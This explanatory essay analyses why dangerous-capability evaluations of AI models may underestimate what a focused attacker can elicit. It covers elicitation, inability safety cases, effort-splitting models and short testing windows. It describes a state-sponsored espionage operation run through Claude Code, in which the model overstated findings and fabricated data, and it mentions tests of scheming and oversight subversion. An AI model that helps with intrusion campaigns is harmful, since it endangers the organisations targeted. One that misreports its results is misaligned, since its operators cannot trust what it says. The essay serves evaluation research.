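# Single-goal attackers and evaluators who must cover many AI risks

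## What evaluators measure and what a single-goal attacker can add

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would cause severe harm, or can help a person do it. Companies that develop the most capable models run these tests before they release a new one. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute also run them, as do outside organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that studies how well models work without human help. All of these are called evaluators here. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on the results.

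An evaluator has to look for many kinds of harm in one model, often within days or weeks. A single-goal attacker, meaning a person or group that works only on getting a model to succeed at one harmful task, can ignore everything else the model might do. How much does this focus widen the gap between the capability that tests find and the capability that a determined user could reach?

### Five risk domains

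Evaluators sort severe harms into risk domains and test each one separately. The usual five are biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous action and persuasion. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company released in September 2026, includes tests from most of these domains. On multiple-choice virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. In chemistry, specialists worked through a catastrophic scenario with the model and rated its help from 0 (no better than a textbook or simple web search) to 4 (the level of a world-leading expert).

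A common cyber test is the capture-the-flag task, a contained hacking exercise that the model solves by finding a hidden string of characters. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) mentions tasks in which the model must identify the file that contains a vulnerability. Harder tests use a cyber range, a simulated network on which an attack takes many steps. To test autonomy, Anthropic gives the model the company's own code, logs and messages from a past date and asks it to find the cause of a fault that engineers later traced. To test persuasion, evaluators have the model run an influence campaign lasting several weeks on simulated social media. Mythos 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 on two such campaigns, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the scores were near the test's ceiling and because Claude itself played the people the campaign was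 supposed to sway.

Two of the chemists rated the model on a par with a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. They were rating the same model on the same scale, so the difference probably came from what they asked for, how they asked, or how strictly they marked.

### Elicitation and the capability gap

Elicitation is the work a tester or user does to get the best performance out of a finished model. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques, including prompting the model to break a task into parts, giving it tools such as a command line, and producing many answers and keeping the best. Another is building a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which it can try something, look at the result and try again. Fine-tuning changes the model itself through additional training on a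 narrower set of data or tasks. A token budget caps how much text, counted in word pieces called tokens, a model may process in one attempt, so a larger budget lets it work for longer. The Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training compute would have.

A score therefore depends on both the model and the elicitation effort. Measured capability is the performance an evaluation recorded with the elicitation it used. Achievable capability is the best performance a stated actor could get from the same model with that actor's effort and resources. The capability gap is achievable capability minus measured capability on the same task. The gap is defined only for a particular actor, since a student with a subscription and an intelligence service will not get the same work out of the same model.

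### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model that completes a task can do at least that much, but a model that fails may either lack the capability or have been tested with a poor prompt, a clumsy scaffold or too small a token budget. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can establish a lower bound on capability but never an upper bound. They argue that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the most out of a model. More training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might let it succeed where it failed before. A model that only just fails at every part of a dangerous task may also learn the missing skill from material in a user's prompt.

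A test that finds no harmful output is still evidence about a model's safety, but the evidence is much stronger for common failures than for rare ones. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how much such a result should change a person's mind. Suppose a model produces harmful output either at rate p or at a lower rate rp, where r is a fraction. If n independent prompts produce no harm, the odds on the higher rate are multiplied by ((1 − p)/(1 − rp))ⁿ. With 520 prompts and r at one half, that factor is about 0.07 when p is 1 percent, which is strong evidence for the lower rate. When p is 0.1 percent, the factor is 0.77, which is very weak evidence.

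The imbalance that Barnett and Thiergart describe again applies in full when the question is whether a model is capable of something under any elicitation at all. If a test has a false-positive rate of ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model has the capability by 1/ε, or twentyfold where ε is 5 percent. Finding no successes leaves the odds about where they were, however many prompts the tester has used.

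Kaur also gives a general form of the calculation, which shows how the effort put into a test affects what a failure implies. Let q₁ be the chance that a test procedure succeeds if the worrying hypothesis is true, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds if the hypothesis is false. One failure then multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀). Suppose the hypothesis is that a determined attacker could get the model to do the task, the starting odds are even, and q₀ is zero. If the evaluator's elicitation would have found the capability nine times out of ten, one failure lowers the probability to about 9 percent. If it would have found the capability only one time in ten, the probability is still 47 percent. Repeating the weak test does not help much, because the formula can be applied to each failure in turn only if the trials are independent, and a hundred runs with the same bad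 scaffold all share its fault. Nobody knows q₁, so it is hard to say how much a failure should lower the probability.

### The inability argument

Developers still have to make claims about what their models cannot do. Many do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. In the simplest kind, the inability argument, the developer argues that the model is safe to release because it cannot do the dangerous task, even for someone who tries hard. Goemans and colleagues put the claim as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards". They contrast it with arguments that rely on safeguards to restrain a capable model, or on the model's own good conduct.

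In their template for cyber risk, a developer first describes how harm could come about, specifying an attacker, a method and a target for each scenario. It then chooses test tasks that stand in for the real activity and sets a score that the model must stay below. After running the tests, it must also argue that the evaluators did not under-elicit the model. Modest elicitation may be enough if the attacker is unskilled, but for a sophisticated attacker the template calls for the best known prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, improved repeatedly until further work brings little gain. Even then, a state may hold training data that no evaluator has, such as a private database of software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest setting the threshold conservatively, but nobody can tell whether that safety margin is wide enough without some idea of how large the capability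 gap gets.

The inability argument needs an upper bound on a model's capability, but tests supply a lower one. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, raises the same problem. The safety case concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, but the objection also applies to misuse by people. The tests record behaviour on particular tasks, while the claim is that a capability is absent. The paper therefore holds that behavioural tests of a black-box model cannot by themselves give the assurance that a high-stakes release requires.

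Barnett and Thiergart argue that, for misuse, evaluators need to find only what human attackers could get a model to do, rather than everything it could ever do. If evaluators are reliably better at elicitation than those attackers, their failure to find a capability is good evidence that the attackers will fail too. Barnett and Thiergart thought this was feasible in principle but did not think the evaluations of 2024 achieved it.

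In 2024, Goemans and colleagues wrote that developers relied largely on inability arguments. That is now only partly true for the strongest models. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons, and relies on safeguards to keep that risk low. For novel weapons, however, Anthropic still makes an inability argument. It found that the model could not replace the rare experts such work requires, and that gaps in ideas and knowledge remained "even with persistent effort". The strength of this argument depends on how persistent that effort was compared with that of a well-funded team working on nothing else.

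### Focus and the attacker's other advantages

A complete case for releasing a model has to hold in every risk domain. Goemans and colleagues make a separate safety case for each domain, and within each one the developer must deal with several kinds of attacker and attack. An attacker needs only one attack to work, but may not put more effort into that task than the evaluator did. A large developer can employ a whole team for cyber alone, and METR's tests of Mythos 5.1 focused on the automation of AI research. The evaluator necessarily has more to cover, but whether this produces a large capability gap is an empirical question.

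An operation that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 shows how a single-goal attacker can work. According to *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), a Chinese state-sponsored group had built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for the single purpose of breaking into chosen organisations and collecting intelligence. It targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful. Most of its tools were ordinary open-source security software. The group's own engineering went into connecting these tools to the model and keeping track of an attack from one session to the next. Anthropic estimated that Claude carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work, and in a shorter account it put human involvement at perhaps four to six critical decisions per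 campaign. Claude's errors hindered the operation. It frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data, and some of the credentials it claimed to have obtained did not work, so the operators had to check its output.

This group had advantages besides focus. Anthropic describes it as well resourced and professionally coordinated, and its members presumably already knew a good deal about breaking into networks if they could assemble such a system. The account does not compare the group with a poorer or less expert team, so it cannot show how much of the result came from concentrating on one goal.

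Strictly speaking, focus concerns only how someone divides a given amount of effort. Take an evaluator's whole budget of staff, money and computing, spend it on one task instead of five domains, and any rise in the score is the effect of focus. An attacker may have four other advantages, which would help just as much if it were pursuing several goals at once:

- A larger total budget. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's own admission that other actors may put significantly more effort into elicitation than the company puts into assessing risk.
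- More time. The release window, which runs from evaluators' first access to a model until its release, is short, while an attacker can go on working with the model for as long as it remains available.
- Prior expertise and tools, such as the private vulnerability data that Goemans and colleagues worry about, or attack software that a group has refined over years.
- Methods that nobody had invented when the evaluators did their tests. A new scaffold can raise the performance of an old model.

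These causes call for different remedies. If focus explains most of a gap, evaluators could close much of it by dividing the domains among specialist teams. If the gap comes from budgets, closing it requires more spending. No amount of care before release is enough to guard against techniques invented later, so for those developers can only rely on safety margins and repeated tests.

Evaluators have advantages too. Developers can test a "helpful-only" version of a model, without the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests, whereas attackers usually face a model that refuses. Developers also know how they trained the model and where it tends to go wrong, and they can share some of this. Anthropic gave METR scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a member of staff and ten business days of access. Developers also have more computing power than almost any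 attacker. But the helpful-only version in Anthropic's biology tests was an earlier snapshot that still occasionally refused or underperformed, and Anthropic acknowledges that some of the weaknesses its testers saw may be more pronounced in that version than in the released model. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that if a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or a thief takes them, attackers are in much the same position as evaluators.

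The capability gap can therefore be negative. An amateur working with a model that refuses will often get less out of it than the developer's own staff did, and Barnett and Thiergart expect evaluators to outperform such attackers. They are less confident about states, whose resources and expertise evaluators may be unable to match. A state also has its own specialists, and using them may be easier than getting a model to do the work, unless the model can do something they cannot or makes an attack much cheaper. The 2025 espionage operation suggests that at least one state-sponsored group already thought using the model was worth the effort.

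## How splitting effort across domains affects a test result

An evaluator who divides one budget among five risk domains has less for each than an attacker who puts the same budget into one. How much this lowers the evaluator's score depends on how quickly scores rise with effort. A small model illustrates this relationship, using constants chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. Real cases can show where the model fits and where it does not.

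### A model with logarithmic returns

Suppose evaluators have total effort E and divide it equally among n domains, so that each domain gets E/n. An attacker spends effort A on one domain. Both work on the same AI model with equally good methods, and every tenfold increase in effort raises the score by b points. The attacker's score then exceeds the evaluators' score by

shortfall = b × [log₁₀(A/E) + log₁₀(n)].

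This shortfall is the capability gap for that attacker. The log₁₀(n) term comes from splitting effort across domains, and the log₁₀(A/E) term comes from unequal budgets.

With five domains, log₁₀(n) is about 0.70, so an attacker whose budget equals the evaluators' whole budget scores 0.70b higher, or 7 percentage points if b is 10 points. An attacker with one fifth of the evaluators' total scores the same as they do, and one with a tenth scores 0.30b lower. The evaluators' disadvantage grows slowly as they add domains, with the move from five to ten adding another 0.30b.

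Logarithmic returns are a natural guess when nobody knows how hard a task is. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, considers a task that will take an unknown amount of resources between x and y. If every order of magnitude in that range is equally likely, the chance of having succeeded after spending z is log(z/x)/log(y/x). Suppose it might take anything from 1 to 1,000 days of work to get a model to do a task. Then b, the gain from each tenfold increase in effort, is one third, and five times as much effort raises the chance of success by about 23 percentage points. A benchmark of many tasks behaves similarly if their difficulties are spread evenly over several orders of magnitude. In a second essay, Cotton-Barratt argues that whole fields of research show roughly logarithmic returns, but warns that the approximation can fail near the beginning or end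 of a field. It can also fail for test scores near zero or the maximum, because scores cannot go past those limits.

Fuzzing, a way of finding bugs by feeding a program huge numbers of semi-random inputs, provides some experimental support. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed more than four years of processor time spent on almost three hundred open-source programs. Each doubling of the number of machines added about the same number of vulnerabilities, and a straight line against the logarithm of the machine count explained over 97 percent of the variation. They simulated the extra machines by rescaling the clock in records of longer runs, assuming that machines could share work without loss.

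Extra effort helps more in other searches. *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries* (2026) reports that the number of issues found by a panel of AI judges grew roughly as the number of judges to the power 0.69. At that rate, five times the effort finds about three times as many issues, so an evaluator who splits effort evenly across five domains would miss about two thirds of the issues that full effort would find in each. The logarithm may therefore understate how much is lost by splitting effort when the result is a count of discoveries.

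Evaluators need not divide their effort equally. If they give half of it to cyber and split the rest evenly among the other four domains, dividing the effort lowers their test result by 0.30b in cyber and by 0.90b in each of the others. An attacker who can choose the domain will prefer one of those four. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, describe a model by the economist Hal Varian in which a system's reliability may depend on the sum of everyone's efforts, on the smallest effort or on the largest. A safety case that has to hold in every domain depends on the smallest effort. Within a single domain, the largest effort matters most, since one team's success is enough.

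### Work that serves every domain

The basic formula is too pessimistic because it assumes that work for one domain never helps with another. A good scaffold, a reliable way to run thousands of tests and a helpful-only version of the model can be useful in several domains, although a virologist's time is of little use in a persuasion test. If a fraction s of all effort serves every domain, each domain receives E × [s + (1 − s)/n]. With five domains and s = 0.5, each receives 0.6E, and the loss from splitting effort falls from 0.70b to 0.22b.

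| Attacker's effort | Shortfall with no shared work | Shortfall with half the work shared |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the evaluators' total | 1.70b | 1.22b |
| Equal to the evaluators' total | 0.70b | 0.22b |
| One fifth of the total | 0 | −0.48b |
| One tenth of the total | −0.30b | −0.78b |

A negative number means the evaluators score higher than the attacker. In the right-hand column, an attacker needs 60 percent of the evaluators' total effort to match their score, three times as much as when the evaluators share no work.

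Effort includes several resources, and evaluators can move money between domains more easily than expertise. Separate teams working at the same time can each use the whole release window, so E means staff time and computing, not calendar days.

### Fixed costs and thresholds

The mild effect of breadth seen so far depends on scores rising smoothly with effort. Suppose a model scores nothing in a domain without a specialist tool that takes 30 staff-days to build. Evaluators who split 100 staff-days evenly across five domains have 20 for each, so they never finish the tool. An attacker with 100 staff-days finishes it with 70 to spare. The evaluators then miss the attacker's entire score because of breadth, since they could have built the tool if they had worked only on that domain. Even an attacker with 40 staff-days, less than half the evaluators' total, could build it. More generally, this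 happens when the tool takes more than E/n staff-days but less than both A and E. If it takes more than E, the evaluators could not build it even by working only on that domain, so the gap is also due to their limited total effort.

A fixed amount of initial work matters even when both sides have time for it. If the tool takes 15 days, the evaluators have 5 left to use it and the attacker has 85. The attacker then has 17 times as much effort left, so the shortfall rises from 0.70b to 1.23b. Cotton-Barratt similarly warns that when a task combines a part of unknown difficulty with a large, predictable one, returns are not even approximately logarithmic until someone has finished the predictable part. Hacking benchmarks that specialist teams have re-run with their own tools provide some evidence on whether such initial work is common in AI testing.

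A small shortfall can also matter a great deal if a release decision depends on a threshold. Suppose a developer will release a model without extra safeguards if it scores below 50 percent on a cyber test, and the evaluators record 46 percent. If b is 10 points and none of the evaluators' work serves more than one domain, an attacker with the same total budget reaches 53 percent, which is above the threshold. If half the evaluators' work served every domain, the attacker would reach only about 48 percent and the decision would stand. The shortfall formula thus gives the minimum safety margin for a given attacker. With equal budgets, the margin is 7 points in the first case and 2.2 in the second, and it grows by 10 points for every factor of ten by which the attacker outspends the evaluators.

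### Many attackers are a separate problem

An AI model with many users may also face many attempts at misuse, which makes at least one success more likely however focused the attackers are. If 20 attackers each make one independent attempt with a 5 percent chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 64 percent. The result is the same if all 20 also pursue other goals, or if one attacker makes all 20 attempts, provided each attempt is still independent and has the same chance of success. An evaluator who reports a 5 percent success rate may have measured the capability accurately, but it would be a mistake to treat that rate as the chance that anybody succeeds. Focus affects the result only by changing the odds of each attempt. If it raised them from 5 to 7 percent, the chance of at least one success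 in 20 attempts would rise from 64 to 77 percent.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is now the average success rate and n the number of attempts, is an upper bound when the underlying rate varies. Suppose the 5 percent figure reflects a one-in-ten chance that the model can do the task half the time and a nine-in-ten chance that it cannot do it at all. Twenty attempts then give only about a 10 percent chance of any success, because most of the uncertainty is about whether the model can do the task at all, which is the same for every attempt. Knowing how strongly the attempts are correlated is not enough to determine the chance of success either. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) constructs two cases with the same average success rate, 10 percent, and the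 same correlation between pairs of attempts. With unlimited attempts, the chance of any success approaches 100 percent in one case and 53 percent in the other.

Real results also fall short of the simple formula. *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build software and operate it through a screen, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three attempts at each of 29 game-development tasks. The model solved 37.9 percent of them on the first attempt and 62.1 percent within three. If the attempts had been independent and every task had the same success rate, it would have solved about 76 percent within three. It solved ten of the 18 tasks on all three attempts. Attackers who use different methods may be less alike than repeated runs of one agent, so the shortfall may be smaller for them.

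An attacker also has to recognise a success. Bay and Yearick point out that a model may produce a correct answer among many wrong ones, with no way for the user to tell which is correct. A large number of attempts is therefore more useful to a hacker, who can usually see whether a break-in worked, than to someone with 20 conflicting answers to a biology question, who may have no quick way to check them.

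### Anderson's argument about attack and defence

Security researchers have long held that defenders must find every flaw while attackers need only one. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the computer scientist Ross Anderson illustrated this with an imagined product as complex as Windows 2000. It has a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. Paddy, who works for the Irish Republican Army, wants to break into a British Army computer and can do 1,000 hours of testing a year. Brian, who has to stop him, benefits from 10 million hours of testing a year.

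A million such bugs together produce one discovery per 1,000 hours, so Paddy finds one in his first year. Brian finds about 10,000, or 1 percent of the total, so the chance that he has found Paddy's bug is also 1 percent. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10 percent, but those figures would require 100 million hours of testing. Correcting them strengthens his point.) Brian would need roughly 690 million hours, or 690,000 times Paddy's effort, for an even chance of finding Paddy's bug. In the logarithmic model, by contrast, evaluators covering five domains need only five times the attacker's effort to match the attacker.

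Paddy has the advantage because he can search anywhere in the system and use whatever bug he finds, while Brian has to find the same one. This advantage doesn't come from focus, and Anderson separated the two ideas in a later paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*. He argued that concentrating on part of a program helps only if the attacker is better than the defender at choosing which part to study, since one area is as good as another if bugs are scattered at random. This differs from the Wild West, where bandits could gather their forces against one bank while the sheriff's men had to guard them all. Anderson thought the large number of rare bugs mattered more than focus.

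Concentrating can even be a disadvantage for someone who would be happy with any success. In *The Industrial Age of Hacking*, Nosco, Marrero and colleagues divided 12 people from US Cyber Command into two teams. The teams took turns working on two fixed programs and choosing freely from about a thousand. Their automated tests found 2 to 4 distinct bugs per trial under the narrow approach and 23 to 49 under the broad one. The comparison was uneven because the two fixed programs were harder than average and a thousand programs contain more bugs than two. Nosco and colleagues accept this, but say it reflects the choice real hackers face. An attacker who needs to get into one particular system does not have that choice.

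Unlike Brian, evaluators who test a model's capabilities measure what they find and don't patch it. Brian gains little from finding a different bug from Paddy's, because fixing it leaves Paddy's in place. An evaluator who finds any way of getting a model to do a dangerous task has shown that the model can do it, even if an attacker later finds another way. If the army had asked Brian only whether the system could be broken into, his organisation would have had an answer in about an hour, because it does 10 million hours of testing a year, or more than 1,000 every hour. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* makes the same distinction, noting that discovering a flaw changes what people know but the system doesn't change until the flaw is repaired.

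Anderson's argument does apply once a developer relies on safeguards rather than on the model's inability. A safeguard has to withstand every method of getting round it, including ones the developer has never seen, and blocking one method may leave others open. The argument also has some force within a risk domain if the domain contains many dangerous tasks that each need different elicitation. An attacker picks one task, while the evaluator tests a sample and may miss it. If each of five domains contains 20 such tasks, n is 100 rather than 5, and the loss from splitting effort rises from 0.70b to 2b. The number of domains on an evaluator's list is therefore only a rough guide to n.

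A defender also fares worse when different people find different flaws, as Anderson's example assumes they mostly do. According to Anderson and Moore, Andy Ozment's study of the FreeBSD operating system found that people were likely to rediscover many of its vulnerabilities, which makes fixing them more worthwhile. Böhme and Falk's results also suggest that fixing bugs is worthwhile when attackers and defenders use the same fuzzer. In their hypothetical example, Google uses 2.5 million machines for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker with 250 million machines would then find at most five more in a month.

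Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, believes AI is now shifting the advantage from attackers to defenders. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview helped it find 271 vulnerabilities, which it fixed in a single release in 2026. In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla grants that an attacker can concentrate months of expensive human work on finding one bug, but argues that this advantage shrinks when every bug becomes cheap to find, because the number of defects is finite. The security expert Bruce Schneier agreed in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026), provided that defenders can fix the bugs and get the updates to users quickly. An AI developer that finds a dangerous capability in its model can't fix it as simply as a software bug.

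### Slopes, fixed costs and shared work

Applying the model to a real case requires the slope b, which evaluators can measure by testing the same AI model on the same tasks with different amounts of effort. The UK AI Security Institute has done this for computing by raising the token budget. However, a slope for computing may not hold for staff time, and a slope measured between two low budgets may not hold at higher ones.

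Calculating the effort ratio A/E also requires specifying an attacker. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that evaluators say in advance which attacker they are imitating. Such assumptions go out of date. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, evaluators judge whether an attack is realistic partly by the time and expertise it would take. Sistany (2026), in *After Cheap Discovery*, notes that AI reduces both, yet certifiers revisit a certificate when the product changes or the certificate expires, not when attacks become easier.

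Fixed costs can be identified from records of what a tool took to build and a jump in the score once a team has it. The shared part of the work is harder to observe, because someone must determine whether work done for one domain improved results in another, and it can change the answer considerably. Suppose evaluators covered five domains, and a specialist team with ten times their total budget scores 20 points higher. If b is 10 points, the larger budget accounts for 10 of the 20. If the evaluators shared no work between domains, breadth accounts for another 7, leaving 3 for expertise or later methods. If half of their work served every domain, breadth accounts for only 2.2 points and the unexplained part grows to 7.8.

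## How much time testers get before a release

If separate teams work in parallel, a short testing period before release affects an evaluator covering many domains no more than one covering a single domain. Both still fall behind an attacker with more time. If two teams are the same size and returns are logarithmic, a team with two weeks scores about 1.4b lower than one with a year. Splitting effort five ways lowers the score by half as much, 0.70b.

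### From six months to a few days

OpenAI spent up to six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. Testers found dangerous capabilities two months into that period, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes again*. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate OpenAI's models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the report to eight people familiar with the matter.

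Testers with only days would probably have missed whatever took GPT-4's testers two months to find. That inference would be stronger if it were clear what they found and how many people were looking. Better tools may also have shortened the search since. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI credited automated testing with making the work more efficient, and Johannes Heidecke, who leads its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. But the *Financial Times* had reported that OpenAI ran its most demanding misuse tests, which need custom data, fine-tuning and outside experts, only on older and less capable models. Automation does not obviously make up for skipping those tests on newer models.

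Another complaint was that testers often worked with a checkpoint, an intermediate version of a model that is still in training. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Checkpoints have not always been that close to the final model. In its system card for the o1 models, OpenAI (2024) reported how a near-final version of o1-preview and the final version did on capture-the-flag tasks, with 12 attempts at each task. The near-final version solved 26.7 percent of the high-school-level tasks and 2.5 percent of the professional ones, while the final version solved 43.0 and 7.3 percent. OpenAI rated the cyber risk as low either way, but a difference of 16 percentage points could matter for a model closer to a threshold.

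By July 2026, some outside testers were telling reporters for Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they had days instead of weeks for testing. Testers also complained that they often had to share a single, speed-capped connection to the model, and that larger tests were consuming more and more expensive computing. Sharing a connection reduces the benefit of working in parallel. If five groups share one equally for two weeks, each can run only as many tests as it could run in less than three days with sole use.

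Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, blamed these problems on access being voluntary. Companies choose whether to grant it, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. If he is right, short testing periods are largely a commercial choice, and developers could lengthen them without any advance in testing methods.

### METR's test of o1-preview

METR's work on o1-preview in 2024 is a well-documented example of a short testing period. OpenAI gave METR an early version of the model on 26 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September. METR stopped testing on 9 September, three days before the release. It therefore had two weeks with some version of the model, including six days with o1-preview itself.

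METR tested o1-preview on multi-step tasks in simulated computer environments. With a basic scaffold, the model struggled to use tools and respond to the results, and it scored below models that were already public. Yet it seemed better than those models at making plans, writing code in one go and suggesting corrections. METR adapted the scaffold to these strengths, for example by having the agent choose among several options at each step. The score rose to about the level of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model, on METR's standard scaffold. The same changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models.

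METR could not confidently put an upper bound on the model's capabilities. A little work on the scaffold had raised performance substantially. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and only a small proportion seemed to reflect fundamental limits of the model. METR expected that more computing power at the time of use, or a little fine-tuning, would improve the results further.

o1-preview's score was apparently still rising when METR's access to the model ended. METR was testing autonomy and had left biology, persuasion and the remaining risks to others. A narrower assignment would therefore hardly have helped, but another month might have. Anyone who used the model after its release could continue where METR had stopped.

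More testing effort does not always improve results much. In 2025 METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with up to 32 million tokens per attempt, the largest budget it had used, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Two other scaffolds seemed to do worse than METR's own, although METR could not run them on exactly the same tasks. METR did not think it had underestimated the model enough to change its conclusions.

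That judgement also depended on OpenAI's assurance to METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently. Such information can save outside testers weeks of searching for a good scaffold, if it is accurate and complete. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text before publication.

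### Who tests each domain

According to the o1 system card, OpenAI tracked four categories of risk, and two outside organisations examined autonomy and scheming in more depth.

| Domain | OpenAI's own tests | Outside testers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | More than a hundred capture-the-flag tasks | Individual security experts |
| Biological and chemical | Mainly questions about creating biological threats | Individual scientists |
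| Persuasion | Four tests of persuasion and manipulation | Not among the listed areas of expert testing |
| Autonomy | Interview questions for research engineers, coding problems and longer tasks | METR |
| Scheming | An automated search for deception in about 100,000 answers | Apollo Research |

These groups worked in parallel. The individual experts had access to successive versions from early August to mid-September, which included METR's two weeks. METR and Apollo Research, which studies scheming, used their own staff. Inside OpenAI, the work was less divided. One team, Preparedness, was responsible for linking test results to risk levels in all four tracked categories, and a single advisory group reviewed its evidence. One in-house cybersecurity expert checked by hand that the harder hacking tasks required an attack of some difficulty.

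The coverage was also uneven. In its work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, OpenAI focused on biology because it considered the barriers to entry lowest there. Apollo Research used basic agents with only modest elicitation. A domain's inclusion in a system card is therefore weak evidence of how much effort it received, and public documents rarely show how a developer divided staff hours and computing among domains. Without those figures, outsiders can't calculate how much covering many domains lowered a particular score.

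Testers divided the work on later models in a similar way. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside groups testing GPT-5 examined long-horizon autonomy, scheming, deception and the subversion of oversight, the feasibility of laboratory plans, and offensive hacking. The tests included METR's measurements and a virology test by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. Some groups received versions of the model with fewer safeguards. When METR tested Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, it focused mainly on the automation of AI research.

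Outside organisations thus mostly specialise, so they don't have to divide their effort among many risks. In its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR considered only whether AI could greatly accelerate AI research or survive and spread without human help. It left out misuse, persuasion, and chemical and biological weapons. The need to divide effort falls mainly on the developer and on any government institute that tries to cover everything. The US and UK AI safety institutes did not try to cover everything when they tested o1 together in 2024. They described their results as a partial assessment in a specific set of domains (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

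### Work that happens before the release window

A two-week release window would be far too short if testers had to start from nothing. According to Apollo Research's *The Evals Gap* (2024), one suite of good tests can take a small research team several months of full-time work, and running the tests is often only about a tenth of the total effort. At that ratio, two weeks of running tests would require about 18 weeks of other work. One team building suites for five domains in succession, at three months each, would need 15 months.

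Evaluators need tasks that represent a whole domain, a fair way of scoring them and comparisons with earlier models, while an attacker who wants to break into one network only has to find out whether the break-in works. Apollo Research wrote that existing tests amounted to spot checks of their domains and covered a small number of the ways harm could come about. An evaluator can spend months building a careful test suite and still leave out the task an attacker cares about.

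Developers can reasonably reply that they have standing teams that start work before a model is finished, reuse test suites from one model to the next, and can test during training. OpenAI tested o1 throughout its training and development, with a final round before release. METR used largely the same tasks on GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so it did not have to build them again. In the earlier model, building a reusable suite is a fixed cost that evaluators have already covered when the testing window opens.

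However, test suites can't be reused indefinitely, because they become less useful as models improve. Amin Karbasi of Cisco told Axios that benchmarking was in crisis, with models scoring so highly that the tests no longer separated them. Replacements can be expensive. One company asked EquiStamp, which builds and runs tests for others, to build a harder version of a cyber benchmark using serious unpublished vulnerabilities. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, said that each vulnerability could cost $50,000 to $100,000, and that he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

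Old tasks can also contain faults. METR found seven problematic tasks while checking GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's failures. Removing them raised the model's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes, a small change compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes half the time.

Elicitation is harder to prepare in advance than a test suite. The scaffold that helped o1-preview did much less for other models, so METR could not have built it before learning how o1-preview behaved. Testing earlier checkpoints helps testers prepare if those checkpoints behave like the finished model. Outside testers can do this only if the developer gives them access well before release.

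### What more time would allow

In a January 2026 paper, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues argue that one to three weeks is usually enough for testers to try basic prompting, run public benchmarks and find obvious weaknesses. In that time, testers can seldom design a new method, build a scaffold for the model or repeat a test that went wrong. With longer access, they can do all of these and repeat tests often enough to separate real differences from chance.

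Charnock and colleagues base this argument on published evaluation reports and discussions with experts. They did not compare the scores of testers who had short and long access to the same model, and they assume that staff numbers stay the same, so that longer access means more expert hours. METR's experience with o1-preview fits their account, but the case of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows that further effort can bring little benefit once a tester has a good scaffold and a large token budget.

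Outside testers had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Under the European Union's code of practice, 20 business days is adequate for most evaluations, and Charnock and colleagues found no developer that had given outsiders more than that. METR had half that time, ten business days, with Claude Mythos 5.1. Doubling METR's time would add 0.30b under logarithmic returns, less than half of what evaluators lose by splitting effort among five domains.

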